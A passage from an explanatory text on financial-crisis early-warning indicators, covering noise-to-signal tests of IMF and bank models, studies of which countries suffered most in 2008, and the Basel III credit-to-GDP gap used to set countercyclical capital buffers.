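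The US General Accounting Office (GAO), which works for Congress, was more critical. Its 2003 report, *International Financial Crises*, found that the Fund's warning models had predicted many crises that did not occur, and that the Fund's main economic forecasts had failed to anticipate past crises. The IMF replied that the audit overstated the weight of both tools in practice. GAO answered that they were the only mature and quantifiable parts of the process the Fund had introduced in 2001 to assess vulnerability.

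The two assessments are compatible, because a model whose alarms are mostly false can still be more informative than a credit rating that hardly changes.

### A threshold chosen for profit

Deutsche Bank launched its own model, the Alarm Clock, in January 2000 to forecast currency falls one month ahead in 19 emerging markets. The bank re-estimated it every six months. Peter Garber, a strategist at the bank, described the model's first 20 months at a forum in November 2001 (transcript in IMF 2016). The period was fairly tranquil, with only six currency falls of at least 10 percent in a month. The model raised 48 alarms for falls of that size in 369 country-months.

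Garber's account of the error rates was partly muddled, but his figures fit best with four correct alarms, 44 false ones and two misses. That would give these rates:

- hit rate: 4/6 = 67 percent
- false-alarm rate: 44/363 = 12 percent
- noise-to-signal ratio: 0.12/0.67 = 0.18
- false-alarm share: 44/48 = 92 percent

Nine in ten alarms were false, even though the noise-to-signal ratio is better than the real exchange rate's in the original study. As with the Credit Suisse First Boston model, this is because few months fall within a one-month window before a crisis. The hit rate is also very uncertain because there were only six events, and one more miss would have lowered it to 50 percent.

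The bank had accepted many false alarms because they cost it little. To set the threshold, it simulated a trading strategy that held a currency while the estimated probability was low and sold it when the probability rose. A threshold of 2.1 percent earned the highest profit on past data. Under the c/(c + m) rule, that is the right choice for someone who loses about 47 times as much from a miss as from a false alarm. The ratio is plausible for a trader, who gives up a little interest by leaving a currency for a month but could lose a quarter of the investment by staying in during a crash.

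Garber said that profits in live use were of about the same order of magnitude as on the data used to choose the threshold. Some "false" alarms may have contributed to these profits. An alarm counted as false if the currency fell by less than 10 percent, but a trader who had bet against a currency that fell by 7 percent still made money. Garber was describing his own bank's product, and other traders might have preferred a different threshold. The bank ran separate models for falls of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 percent. Their signals often conflicted, and the bank suggested that clients choose one model or follow the majority.

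Edison described the early record of another private model, Goldman Sachs's, as "quite reasonable" because at a three-month horizon it had signaled crises in Brazil, Ecuador and Turkey, though it missed heavy pressure on Colombia's currency. These hits and misses are not enough to judge the model without a count of false alarms, because it produces new forecasts every month.

### Stricter tests of the signals approach

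The tests on 1997 were lenient in counting a signal as correct if a crisis began at any time in the next 24 months. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly… signals of currency crises* argues that this overstates an indicator's predictive value and understates the number of false alarms. It instead tests whether a signal predicts a crisis a fixed time ahead, such as six or 12 months, using data from 1970 to 1995 to choose the thresholds and data from 1996 to 2002 to test them. It also takes its crisis dates from Kaminsky's published lists, since a researcher who uses the same data to date crises and to predict them is likely to get flattering results.

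Testing signals at a fixed distance from a crisis shows how early an indicator gives warning, but it is too strict as a measure of practical value. A signal nine months before a crisis is still useful to a finance ministry, even if the test required 12, so the 24-month window is closer to what a ministry needs.

The 2015 paper still described the out-of-sample evidence on warning systems as mixed, and the later test by Boonman and colleagues did not settle the question.

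## Tests on the 2008 crisis: which countries were hit hardest

The 2008 crisis reached most countries within a few months, so economists could set timing aside and ask only which countries suffered most. It allowed a much larger test of vulnerability than the 1997 Asian crisis, for which Berg and Pattillo had ranked 23 countries. In *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the 2008 Crisis*, Rose and Spiegel (2009) looked for pre-crisis conditions that could explain how badly each of 107 countries suffered. They considered this the easy part of building a warning system because they already knew that a crisis had happened and when.

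### One hidden severity behind four outcomes

No single statistic measures how badly a country suffered. A fixed exchange rate may hold while output collapses, and a floating one may fall far enough to protect output. Rose and Spiegel therefore used four outcomes: economic growth in 2008, the change in share prices over that year, the change in the exchange rate against a basket of major currencies, and the change in the country's credit rating between March 2008 and March 2009. They treated severity as a hidden variable that affects all four, and estimated two sets of equations together:

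outcome j in country i = β_j × severity_i + error

severity_i = γ₁ × cause₁ + γ₂ × cause₂ + … + error

Each β shows how strongly an outcome reflects the severity of the crisis, and each γ shows how much a possible cause contributes to that severity. Severity has no natural unit, so the β for share prices is set to 1. A score 10 points lower therefore means a more severe crisis, associated with a further 10-point fall in share prices. Richer countries suffered more. The income estimate implies that a country with twice the income per person scored about 5 points lower.

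A simpler statistical summary of the same four outcomes gives a mostly believable ranking. Iceland is first by a wide margin, followed by Ukraine, Estonia, Argentina and Latvia. Argentina's high rank is harder to believe, because its economy grew by 6 percent in 2008. Japan is only 37th, partly because the yen rose sharply as investors closed positions they had financed by borrowing in yen. The United States, where the crisis began, is 27th, well behind New Zealand, so an indicator that had flagged only the United States would score badly against this ranking.

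### Sixty-three candidate causes

The candidate causes cover bank regulation, credit, asset prices, foreign debt and reserves, government policy, institutions and geography, all measured in 2006 or earlier. Rose and Spiegel added them to the model one at a time, alongside population and income. They repeated this with four other versions of the model. One left out the exchange rate, and another replaced population and income with regional and income groups.

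In the main version, seven of the 63 candidates were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. If none of the 63 had any effect, about three would still pass by chance. Only the growth of the stock market relative to GDP between 2003 and 2006 was significant in all five versions. The table shows it with some indicators closer to those in earlier warning systems. A negative estimate means that higher values went with a worse crisis.

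| Candidate cause | Estimate | Standard error | Significant in the other versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market value relative to GDP, change 2003–06 | −10.2 | 2.0 | 4 of 4 |
| House prices, change 2003–06 | −3.0 | 5.4 | 0 of 4 |
| Bank credit, % of GDP | −0.06 | 0.04 | 3 of 4 |
| Current account, % of GDP | 0.56 | 0.17 | 3 of 4 |
| Real exchange rate, 2000 = 100 | −0.22 | 0.13 | 0 of 3 |
| Reserves, months of imports | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0 of 4 |

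Some of these results are weak because the data are noisy. The 95 percent confidence interval for house prices runs from about −13.5 to 7.6, which includes both zero and an effect as large as the stock market's. The real exchange rate has the expected sign but narrowly misses significance. The effect of the current account disappeared once the model included regional groups. Many of the hardest-hit countries were in Eastern Europe, and the data could not separate the effect of a deficit from that of being in the region.

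The evidence on reserves is more confusing. Rose and Spiegel write that countries with few reserves relative to short-term debt were more vulnerable, but the estimate they print implies that these countries had milder crises. The estimate also loses significance when the model leaves out the exchange rate.

Rose and Spiegel also tested 11 possible causes at once. Almost nothing was significant except the stock market and a variable for Eastern Europe and Central Asia, and those two only after they removed short-term debt. They concluded that "model-based early warning systems are unlikely to predict future crises accurately".

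Rose and Spiegel's first study used data from early 2009, when the crisis was still unfolding. Their update, *Cross-Country Causes and Consequences of the Crisis* (2011), extended the data to include 2009, varied the outcomes and the sample of countries, and tried indicators that had worked for other researchers. Countries with looser credit market regulation now seemed to suffer more, which the first study had not found. Countries with current account surpluses seemed better protected from the slowdown. But Rose and Spiegel still found few clear and reliable indicators.

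### Why Frankel and Saravelos reached a different answer

Jeffrey Frankel, who had devised the 25 percent rule for currency crashes with Rose in 1996, was more optimistic. Frankel and Saravelos (2011), in *Can Leading Indicators Assess Country Vulnerability?*, reviewed 83 studies and counted how often each kind of indicator had been statistically significant. Reserves ranked first, with 50 studies, followed by the real exchange rate with 48, economic growth with 25 and credit growth with 22. The ranking partly reflects which indicators researchers tested most often, but it did not depend on what had happened in 2008. Reserves and the real exchange rate then both helped to explain which countries suffered in 2008–09.

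| | Rose and Spiegel (2009) | Frankel and Saravelos |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Growth, share prices, exchange rate and credit rating, combined into one severity score | Currency, share prices, industrial production, GDP and borrowing from the IMF, each tested separately, plus an index of exchange market pressure |
| Crisis period | Mostly calendar 2008 | Mid-September 2008 to early March 2009 for markets; mid-2008 to mid-2009 for output |
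| Date of indicators | 2006 or earlier | 2007 or earlier |
| Countries | 107 | From 58 for industrial production to 156 for currencies |

Frankel and Saravelos think the crisis dates are the most likely reason for the different results. Suppose one currency rises 15 percent between January and August 2008 and then falls 25 percent, while another holds steady until September and then falls 14 percent. Both end the year about 14 percent down, so annual data show equal damage, even though the first fell much further from September onwards. If the first currency had also been rising for years, annual data would hide the link between past appreciation and the crash. Calendar 2008 also ends too early, since in March 2009 forecasters expected Iceland's economy to shrink by 12 percent that year.

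Poland shows how much the choice of dates and outcomes matters. It comes last of the 40 countries in Rose and Spiegel's published ranking. Yet its currency was among the ten that fell furthest against the dollar between September 2008 and March 2009, while its GDP growth over the year to mid-2009 was among the ten best. A warning for Poland would have been correct about the currency but wrong about growth.

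The two studies' findings on output are closer than their conclusions suggest. With income held constant, past real appreciation predicted a fall in the currency but had no significant relationship with share prices, industrial production, GDP or borrowing from the IMF. Reserves were a better predictor, with various measures significant in half of Frankel and Saravelos's regressions. Reserves relative to foreign debt helped to explain the fall in industrial production and GDP.

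Other researchers' results also depended on which outcome they measured. Rose and Spiegel cite a finding by Marcel Fratzscher that currencies fell against the dollar in 2008 by an average of 23 percent in countries with below-average reserves and 7 percent in those with above-average reserves. According to Frankel and Saravelos, Pelin Berkmen and her co-authors measured how far economists had cut their growth forecasts. They found larger cuts where credit had grown fast and the financial system had borrowed heavily, but little evidence that reserves mattered. The difference makes sense, because a central bank can spend reserves to support its currency but cannot use them to make households repay their loans.

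Even the favorable results leave most of the damage unexplained. Reserves and income explained 4 percent of the variation in exchange market pressure across 151 countries. Adding past appreciation and whether the exchange rate was fixed raised this to 31 percent, but in a sample of only 65 countries. In this second model, it took additional reserves of about 100 percent of GDP to reduce the pressure by one standard deviation. Few countries hold that much. A more realistic difference of 20 percent of GDP would have reduced the pressure by only a fifth of a standard deviation.

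Frankel and Saravelos also calculated how well a threshold would have worked. They used income and the ratio of reserves to foreign debt to estimate each country's probability of borrowing from the IMF during the crisis. With the threshold at one-third, the model correctly flagged about three in ten of the countries that borrowed and gave a false alarm for two in ten of those that did not. The resulting noise-to-signal ratio was 0.67, slightly worse than that of the signals approach on the 1997 crises. No country had an estimated probability above 46 percent, so a threshold of 50 percent would have raised no alarms.

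Frankel and Saravelos did not run a true out-of-sample test either. They drew on earlier crises to choose their indicators, but they estimated the coefficients from the 2008–09 outcomes. An official in 2007 would have known that reserves were worth watching, but not what level should trigger an alarm.

### Credit booms over a longer history

Comparing countries during a single crisis cannot show whether an indicator predicts when a crisis will come. In *Stories of the Twentieth Century for the Twenty-First*, Gourinchas and Obstfeld (2011) used data on many countries from 1973 to 2010, which also let them compare the years before crises with calmer years. They found that domestic credit growth and real currency appreciation were the most robust predictors of financial crises in both rich and emerging economies. In emerging economies, higher reserves also went with a sharply lower probability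 of a crisis. The emerging economies that had avoided a borrowing boom in the 2000s were the most likely to escape the worst effects of the global crisis.

These results expose a weakness in Rose and Spiegel's argument that a reliable warning system must first be able to explain differences between countries. Suppose credit had grown unusually fast in every country before 2008 and in none of them during the 1990s. Credit growth would not explain which countries suffered most in 2008, because it would have been high everywhere, but it would still have given excellent warning that a crisis was coming.

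*Predictable Financial Crises*, by Robin Greenwood, Samuel Hanson, Andrei Shleifer and Jakob Sørensen, estimates that when credit and asset prices have both grown rapidly over the previous three years, the probability of a crisis within the next three is about 40 percent, compared with about 7 percent in normal times. About six in ten warnings based on this signal would therefore be false. Under the c/(c + m) rule, the warnings would still justify precautions for anyone who considers a missed crisis at least one and a half times as bad as a false alarm.

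Both studies measure the relationship using data that include the 2008 crisis, so neither shows what an official could have known in 2006. The Bundesbank study by Beutel and colleagues comes closer, because its logit models would have predicted the 2007–08 crisis out of sample for many countries.

### Whether, where and who

An indicator that helps answer one question about a crisis, such as whether it is coming, where it will start or which countries will suffer once it spreads, can be useless for another. Gourinchas and Obstfeld tested whether domestic conditions raise the risk of a crisis, which bears on the first two questions. Frankel and Saravelos deliberately studied only the third, and describe their subject as "the victims of contagion, not the originators". Rose and Spiegel also tried to explain which countries suffered, but drew a conclusion about warning systems in general.

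An invented example shows how a threshold can find the origin of a crisis and still fail to identify its victims. Country A has a credit boom that ends in a banking crisis. World trade and lending then contract, and each of the other countries loses output according to its exposure:

loss = loss from a domestic crisis + exposure × size of the global shock

The global shock has a size of 10, and all losses are percentages of GDP.

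| Country | Credit growth, percentile | Loss from a domestic crisis | Exposure | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97th | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| B | 60th | 0 | 0.5 | 5 |
| C | 40th | 0 | 0.8 | 8 |
| D | 93rd | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| E | 30th | 0 | 0.05 | 0.5 |

With the threshold at the 90th percentile, credit growth signals a crisis in A and D. If the aim is to predict where the crisis will start, these signals catch the one country of origin and are wrong about one of the other four, for a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.25. If the aim is to predict which countries will lose at least 5 percent of GDP, the same signals catch one of the three that do and are wrong about one of the two that don't, for a ratio of 1.5, which is worse than chance.

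Country C suffers most although its own credit growth was below average. Its banks might have relied on loans from A's banks, which stopped lending when their losses mounted. Its factories might have sold mostly to countries that cut their imports. Neither weakness would show up in an indicator of domestic credit. Moving the threshold would not help, because catching C would mean lowering it to the 40th percentile, where B and D would also signal.

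Rose and Spiegel recognize that a global shock, or one that spread from the United States, could explain their failure to find national causes. In a companion paper on 85 countries, they looked for links through which the crisis might have spread, but found no strong evidence that trade with the United States or holdings of American assets explained which countries suffered. If anything, countries with more exposure to the United States did slightly better.

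This is evidence against the simplest account, in which the damage passed directly from the United States to its trading partners and investors, but it doesn't rule out less direct routes. Fratzscher found that currencies fell further in countries with larger liabilities to the United States, perhaps because American investors were calling in dollars. Philip Lane and Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti, whose work Frankel and Saravelos summarize, found that growth slowed more in countries that were open to trade and had large manufacturing sectors. A country could therefore suffer from the collapse in world trade even if it sold little to the United States.

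A global indicator avoids part of the problem. Alessi and Detken had found that global credit was among the most useful predictors of costly asset price booms. In the example, a threshold on total credit across the five countries might have warned C as well as A, but it would have given D and E the same warning. A government would still need to know its own exposure to decide how seriously to take the warning, but data on a bank's foreign borrowing may show only its immediate lender, not where that lender gets its funds.

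## The Basel III credit gap as a threshold in regulation

Regulators wrote the credit-to-GDP gap into the international rules on bank capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs a bank's losses, while economists were still arguing over what had predicted the 2008 crisis. The gap is the difference between a country's ratio of credit to GDP and the trend of that ratio. Basel III, the rules that bank supervisors from the largest economies agreed after the crisis, includes a countercyclical capital buffer, which is extra capital that banks build up during a credit boom and can use when the boom ends. Under the Basel Committee's *Guidance for national authorities operating the countercyclical capital buffer* (2010), each country's authority starts from the gap and two thresholds. The guidance sets no buffer while the gap is below 2 percentage points, and the full buffer at 10 points.

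### From noise-to-signal tables to a single indicator

The gap comes from research at the BIS. Borio and Lowe (2002), in *Asset prices, financial and monetary stability*, argued that rapid credit growth combined with large rises in asset prices makes financial instability more likely, and that officials could identify the combination in advance. They measured credit and asset prices as deviations from trend because they thought risks built up over years.

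Later that year, Borio and Lowe's *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2002) tested combinations of thresholds on 40 banking crises in a sample of 34 countries. Their preferred pair signaled when credit was at least 4 points above trend and share prices were at least 40 percent above trend. It predicted 60 percent of crises up to three years ahead, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.06. Also requiring an overvalued currency lowered the ratio to 0.03 but reduced the share of crises predicted to a third. Borio and Lowe did not choose thresholds by the lowest ratio alone, because in several cases they could make it as small as they liked by tightening the thresholds.

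In *Assessing the risk of banking crises* (2009), Borio and Drehmann showed how much it matters to require that a threshold catch a minimum share of crises. Using data on 13 crises in 18 industrial countries between 1980 and 2003, they compared the lowest noise-to-signal ratio across all thresholds with the lowest among those that caught at least two-thirds of the crises.

| A signal requires a high credit gap and | Lowest ratio: crises caught | Ratio | With the two-thirds minimum: crises caught | Ratio |
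|---|---|---|---|---|
| high share prices | 46% | 0.04 | 77% | 0.06 |
| a high index of all asset prices | 15% | 0.02 | 77% | 0.14 |
| high share prices or high property prices | 8% | 0.00 | 69% | 0.06 |

In the last row, the "best" thresholds caught one crisis and gave no false signals. With the two-thirds minimum, the indicator caught nine crises and signaled in 4 percent of tranquil years. Borio and Drehmann call two-thirds their preferred minimum in a technical box, but they use three-quarters for the article's main results.

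They also warn against relying on the exact thresholds and advise officials to look at ranges instead. With 13 crises, each one accounts for 7.7 percentage points of the hit rate. The search always tightens the threshold to remove false signals until one more step would miss a crisis needed to meet the minimum hit rate.

The Basel Committee released its *Countercyclical capital buffer proposal* (2010) for comment in July and issued the final guidance in December. The proposal left out asset prices, even though Borio and Drehmann had found that property prices helped warn of the 2008 crisis in several countries, including the United States. The Committee reasoned that asset prices usually fall back towards trend well before a crisis, so a rule that used them would start releasing the buffer too early. In *Anchoring countercyclical capital buffers*, Drehmann, Borio and Tsatsaronis (2011) acknowledge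 that combinations of indicators do somewhat better, but they prefer a single indicator because it is simpler and more transparent.

### Calculating the gap and the buffer

The first step is to divide credit to households and non-financial companies by annual GDP. The Committee wants to include credit from every source, including bonds and foreign loans, because banks can suffer from a boom that other lenders financed. It leaves out government debt, which tends to rise in recessions and would make the credit cycle harder to see.

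The second step is to estimate the trend with a Hodrick–Prescott filter, a standard tool for drawing a smooth line through economic data. If y is the credit-to-GDP ratio and τ is its trend, the filter chooses the values of τ that minimize

Σ (y_t − τ_t)² + λ Σ [(τ_{t+1} − τ_t) − (τ_t − τ_{t−1})]²

The first sum penalizes the trend's distance from the data, and the second penalizes changes in its slope. The trend would follow every movement in credit if λ were zero and would be a straight line if λ were very large.

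Economists normally set λ to 1,600 for business cycles in quarterly data. Drehmann and colleagues assume that credit cycles last four times as long, and the usual adjustment multiplies λ by the fourth power of that ratio. This gives 1,600 × 4⁴ = 409,600, which they round to 400,000. The same adjustment converts the 1,600 that Borio and Lowe had used on annual data to about 400,000 for quarterly data.

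The filter is one-sided, meaning the authority reruns it every quarter on the data available so far and keeps only the latest value of the trend. A gap for 1988 therefore uses no data from after 1988, a safeguard that the signals approach lacked.

The third step turns the gap into a buffer, as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (a bank's assets, with riskier ones counting for more). Between the two thresholds the formula is

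buffer = 2.5 × (gap − 2) / 8

A gap of 6 points gives a buffer of 2.5 × 4/8 = 1.25 percent, so a bank with $200 billion of risk-weighted assets would need an extra $2.5 billion of capital. These are the Committee's figures for the United Kingdom, with the buffer the formula implies.

| Quarter | Credit, % of GDP | Trend | Gap | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 Q3 | 125.4 | 122.6 | 2.8 | 0.25% |
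| 2006 Q1 | 134.3 | 128.1 | 6.2 | 1.31% |
| 2006 Q3 | 140.7 | 130.7 | 10.0 | 2.50% |
| 2007 Q3 | 150.3 | 136.3 | 14.0 | 2.50% |
| 2009 Q1 | 171.3 | 147.5 | 23.8 | 2.50% |

Banks get up to 12 months' notice of an increase in the countercyclical capital buffer. An authority that had followed the credit gap guide would have announced the full buffer in the third quarter of 2006, and it would have taken effect a year later, just as the crisis began.

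Because the required buffer rises gradually, a false signal just above the lower threshold has less effect on banks than an ordinary false alarm. A gap of 2.1 points corresponds to a buffer of only 0.03 percent, and each further point adds 0.31 percentage points.

### Why 2 and 10?

The Basel Committee chose the two thresholds mainly by how early the gap would have crossed them before past crises. The lower threshold had to be low enough for the gap to cross it at least two to three years before a crisis, since banks need a year to raise capital, but high enough that no buffer was required in normal times. The upper threshold had to be low enough for the buffer to reach its maximum before major crises.

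The Committee checked these criteria against 24 past crises. The table below counts how many had an average gap above each threshold.

| Type of crisis | Number | Above 2, third year before | Above 2, last year before | Above 10, last year before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Other domestic | 9 | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Caused by foreign exposures | 6 | 2 | 3 | 3 |

The thresholds have an impressive record for very severe crises, but the Committee chose them to fit those crises. The United Kingdom's 2007 crisis largely determined both thresholds. Of the nine crises, it had the smallest average gap in the third year before the crisis, at 2.9 points, and the lowest peak, with the gap averaging 10.03 points in its highest year. An upper threshold of 11 would have failed the Committee's test for the United Kingdom.

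Japan's crisis, which the Committee dates to late 1992, shows a different weakness. The gap averaged about 12 points in each of the third, fourth and fifth years before the crisis, enough to require the full buffer. In the final year before it, the gap averaged 2.5 points, which implies a buffer of about 0.15 percent. An authority that raised and lowered the buffer according to the formula would have released nearly all the capital before the crisis started.

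Drehmann and colleagues tested the gap more formally on 36 crises. They counted a crisis as predicted if the gap exceeded the threshold at any time in the three years before it.

| Threshold | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 38% | 0.43 |
| 6 | 75% | 21% | 0.28 |
| 10 | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| 12 | 53% | 8% | 0.14 |
| 14 | 42% | 5% | 0.13 |

Without a minimum share of crises to predict, choosing the lowest noise-to-signal ratio in the table would give a threshold of 14, which misses more than half of the crises. Requiring two-thirds gives 10, the Committee's upper threshold. That threshold only just qualifies, because it predicts 24 of the 36 crises (67 percent) and 23 would have been too few. Borio and Drehmann had warned about this tipping point.

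The choice of 10 is more robust than that makes it seem, because it is also the best threshold in the table under Alessi and Detken's loss function for any weight on missed crises between about 0.2 and 0.5. At higher weights, a lower threshold is better.

The rule does not support the lower threshold of 2 points. With that threshold, the guide would have called for some extra capital in 38 percent of tranquil quarters, which is hard to reconcile with the aim of requiring none in normal times. The threshold is justified instead by the need for early warning and because a small buffer costs little.

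The ratio of 0.16 also looks too favorable next to the 0.19 for the real exchange rate in the original signals study, because an indicator here has 12 quarters in which to catch a crisis, whereas Kaminsky and colleagues scored every month separately. In a country with a crisis every 22 years or so, a false-alarm rate of 11 percent produces about eight false quarters for each crisis. Even if the gap signaled throughout the three years before every crisis it caught, it would average only eight correct quarters per crisis.

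Drehmann and colleagues point out that some of those false alarms were correct but early. Spain's gap averaged 42 points in 2007. The Committee's 2010 table lists no Spanish crisis after 1993, but Spain needed European loans to rescue its savings banks in 2012. Australia's gap averaged 17 points in 2007, and no banking crisis followed.

### Does hindsight change the gap?

Rochelle Edge and Ralf Meisenzahl calculated the gap for the United States as officials would have seen it at the time and compared it with later estimates. Revisions to the credit and GDP figures made little difference, but the estimated trend changed a great deal once the filter could also use data from later years. They concluded that the gap was an unreliable guide for setting the buffer. An error of 8 points in the gap would be enough to reduce a full buffer to zero.

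Drehmann and colleagues call this conclusion misleading because officials never have data from the future, and a warning indicator only has to be higher before crises than at other times. It does not need to match the trend that historians will eventually draw. They therefore tested a two-sided gap, which uses the whole history, and reported that it did slightly worse on the full set of crises, with a noise-to-signal ratio of 0.17 against 0.16 for the one-sided gap.

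Their own figures show that hindsight helps a little. At a false-alarm rate of 8 percent, the two-sided gap caught 61 percent of crises and the real-time gap 53 percent. The two-thirds rule hides this difference because it compares the gaps at different hit rates, with the two-sided gap's ratio of 0.17 measured where it catches 72 percent of crises, not 67 percent. But the two-sided gap also has an unfair advantage, because credit usually falls after a crisis, which lowers the estimated trend and makes the preceding boom look larger. The reply's main point therefore holds, since the real-time gap is only slightly less accurate as a warning.

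In 2018 the econometrician James Hamilton criticised the filter more broadly, arguing that it creates cycles that are not in the data, that it treats the latest observations differently from those in the middle of a series, and that the usual values of λ have no statistical basis. He proposed measuring how far a variable is from a forecast based on its values some years earlier. Mathias Drehmann and James Yetman replied that gaps should be judged by how well they predict crises, and found that gaps based on such forecasts did worse.

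The value of λ affects the predictions. With λ at 1,600, the best noise-to-signal ratio under the two-thirds rule is 0.30, almost twice as high. A straight-line trend through the previous 15 years gives 0.22. Drehmann and colleagues take this as evidence that credit cycles are longer than business cycles. It is also a reason for some caution, because the BIS economists had compared several values of λ and several thresholds on past crises, and each comparison adds a chance of fitting the past by luck.

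### Recessions, poor countries and the years after a bust

Rafael Repullo and Jesús Saurina objected that the gap tends to move against the business cycle. It is often high when growth is low, so a regulator who followed the guide would demand more capital in bad times and less in good ones. They proposed using GDP growth instead.

The credit gap can rise in a recession because GDP falls. Suppose credit is 150 percent of GDP and 2 percentage points above trend, where the guide's recommended buffer is zero. If GDP falls by 4 percent while credit stays the same, the ratio rises to 156 percent. The trend barely moves, so the recommended buffer rises to nearly 2 percent during a recession. The Basel Committee told authorities that it may not be appropriate to follow the guide when the gap has risen only because GDP fell.

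Drehmann and Tsatsaronis of the BIS accept that many criticisms of the gap have merit. Their main reply is that some critics mistake the purpose of the buffer, which is to protect banks from the aftermath of credit booms, not to smooth the economy. Credit kept growing in real terms in more than half of the 156 recessions in their data, so a recession is a poor sign that banks have stopped lending. They also argue that the gap's link with low growth is weaker if one excludes the periods when authorities would have released the buffer.

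GDP growth would be a worse warning sign of banking crises. These are the best results under the two-thirds rule for several indicators that Drehmann and colleagues tested, though the number of crises with data varies from 25 to 45.

| Indicator | Crises caught | False-alarm rate | Noise-to-signal ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit-to-GDP gap | 67% | 11% | 0.16 |
| Credit growth minus GDP growth | 69% | 16% | 0.23 |
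| Property price growth | 68% | 20% | 0.30 |
| Credit growth | 67% | 22% | 0.33 |
| GDP growth | 90% | 54% | 0.60 |

The runner-up needs no estimate of a trend, so using it would avoid the dispute over the filter. *Re-anchoring countercyclical capital buffers* (Gonzalez, Marinho and Lima, 2017) proposed a similar alternative, the growth of the credit-to-GDP ratio, and evaluated it on 34 countries.

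A common threshold in percentage points also treats countries unequally. A gap of 10 points is a third of all credit in a country where credit is 30 percent of GDP, but only a fifteenth where it is 150 percent. Countries with little credit can therefore have a much faster boom before the gap reaches the threshold. But Adam Geršl and Jakub Seidler argued that the gap also wrongly signaled excessive credit in several Central and Eastern European countries, where lending was growing from a low base.

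A large boom can make the guide ineffective for years afterwards, because it raises the trend against which credit is measured. In the British figures, the trend rose from 131 percent of GDP in the third quarter of 2006 to 150 percent in the second quarter of 2009. A credit-to-GDP ratio of 140 percent would have implied almost the full buffer on the first date, but would have been about 10 points below trend on the second. Japan's gap was still negative in all five years before 2008.

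Japan's and Germany's problems in 2008 came from abroad, however. Germany's gap averaged −11 points in the year before the crisis. German and Swiss banks lost money largely on loans to foreigners, notably Americans, and a domestic credit gap does not measure such lending. Basel III partly addresses this by setting each bank's buffer at a weighted average of the rates in the countries where it lends. A bank with 60 percent of its loans in a country with no buffer and 40 percent in one with a 2.5 percent buffer must hold a 1 percent buffer. Drehmann and colleagues found that this version would have done better for German and Swiss banks.

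### Overriding the guide

The Committee never intended the thresholds to be binding. *Countercyclical Capital Buffers*, the 2010 study by Drehmann, Borio and colleagues on which it drew, had concluded that some judgement seemed inevitable. Authorities must calculate and publish the guide, but they can set a higher or lower buffer if they explain why. They can also look at property prices, credit spreads (the extra interest that risky borrowers pay) and surveys of lending conditions. Later BIS guidelines extend this approach to a sectoral buffer, which applies to only one kind of lending, such as home loans.

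The Bank of England used that freedom early, raising the British buffer to 1 percent in 2018, when the gap was far below zero and the guide called for no buffer. This was reasonable because the trend used to calculate the gap still included the boom of the 2000s. But discretion also allows regulators to set the buffer below the guide, and it exposes them to the pressures that a rule was supposed to protect them from. Drehmann and colleagues say that rules are appealing because building up buffers during a boom is politically difficult.

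Releasing the buffer depends even more on judgement. The British gap rose from 14 to 24 points between the third quarter of 2007 and the first quarter of 2009, so following the guide would have kept the buffer at its maximum throughout the worst of the crisis. The gap can rise during a crisis because companies in trouble draw on credit lines that banks have already promised, while GDP falls. Drehmann and colleagues looked for an indicator that could identify the start of a crisis and found nothing reliable. A drop in credit growth below 8 percent gave few false alarms but caught only 43 percent of crises. A credit spread above 2 percentage points caught three of the four crises for which there was data, but its false-alarm rate was 83 percent. Its noise-to-signal ratio was therefore 1.11, which is worse than chance.

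In March 2020, authorities released countercyclical capital buffers because of the pandemic, without waiting for a change in the credit gap. The United Kingdom cut its buffer rate from 1 percent to zero, Sweden from 2.5 percent to zero, and Hong Kong from 2 to 1 percent. Countries such as Spain and Italy had no buffer to release because their rates were already zero. No credit indicator could have predicted the shock, since it did not come from a credit boom.

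### A buffer that needs no warning

That experience strengthened the case for a positive neutral rate, a buffer that banks hold even when risks look normal. The United Kingdom targets a neutral rate of 2 percent and has applied it since July 2023. Sweden and the Netherlands also chose 2 percent, and Spain introduced 0.5 percent in October 2025 as a step towards 1 percent. The Committee supported the practice in 2022 but left it optional. The European Central Bank and the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks across the EU's financial system, supported it in a joint report in January 2025.

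With a neutral rate, authorities set the first part of the buffer without waiting for a warning. Banks therefore bear the cost of that capital in all tranquil quarters, rather than only in the 38 percent when the gap is above 2 points. In return, the capital is available for crises that the gap would miss and for shocks unrelated to credit. This is worthwhile if the extra capital is cheap compared with the damage it prevents, the same condition under which Drehmann and Juselius found that a policymaker with a poor indicator should always take the precaution. Authorities can still use the gap to help decide when to go above the neutral rate. They also still have to decide when to release the buffer, the decision for which the indicators performed worst.

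## How the IMF combines model thresholds with staff judgment

IMF staff can override their models' rating of a country, but the IMF keeps both that rating and the final one confidential. Basel III, by contrast, requires national authorities to publish the credit-gap guide and publicly explain any departure from it.

### Country ratings and tail risks

IMF staff began rating emerging markets in the Vulnerability Exercise in 2001, with 43 countries. They added advanced economies in 2009 and low-income countries in 2011. According to the IMF Independent Evaluation Office (2011), Board members and others had called for advanced economies to be included earlier, but the IMF left them out. Staff therefore did not rate the United States or the United Kingdom in the exercise as the 2008 crisis approached.

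In late 2008, G20 finance ministers asked the IMF to develop a separate procedure, the Early Warning Exercise, with the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which brings together financial regulators and central banks. After a trial run in spring 2009, the two institutions began presenting their findings twice a year to the finance ministers and central bank governors on the IMF's steering committee.

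The IMF uses the Early Warning Exercise to look for tail risks, which are unlikely events that would do great harm to the world economy. The toolkit it published for the exercise (IMF, 2010) combines statistical models with the views of policymakers, academics and market participants. The aim is to find weaknesses early enough for governments to correct them, not to predict when a crisis will start. The IMF says its regular reports cover risks likely enough to affect policy now, while the exercise covers those that might become important. The exercise is also supposed to specify how officials could recognize these risks and what they should then do.

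### How staff set the thresholds

The country ratings start from thresholds. Ahuja, Syed and Wiseman (2017), in *Assessing Country Risk*, describe the version of the signals approach that staff used for emerging markets and low-income countries. For each indicator, they choose the threshold that minimizes the share of crises missed plus the share of calm periods falsely flagged:

C/(A + C) + B/(B + D)

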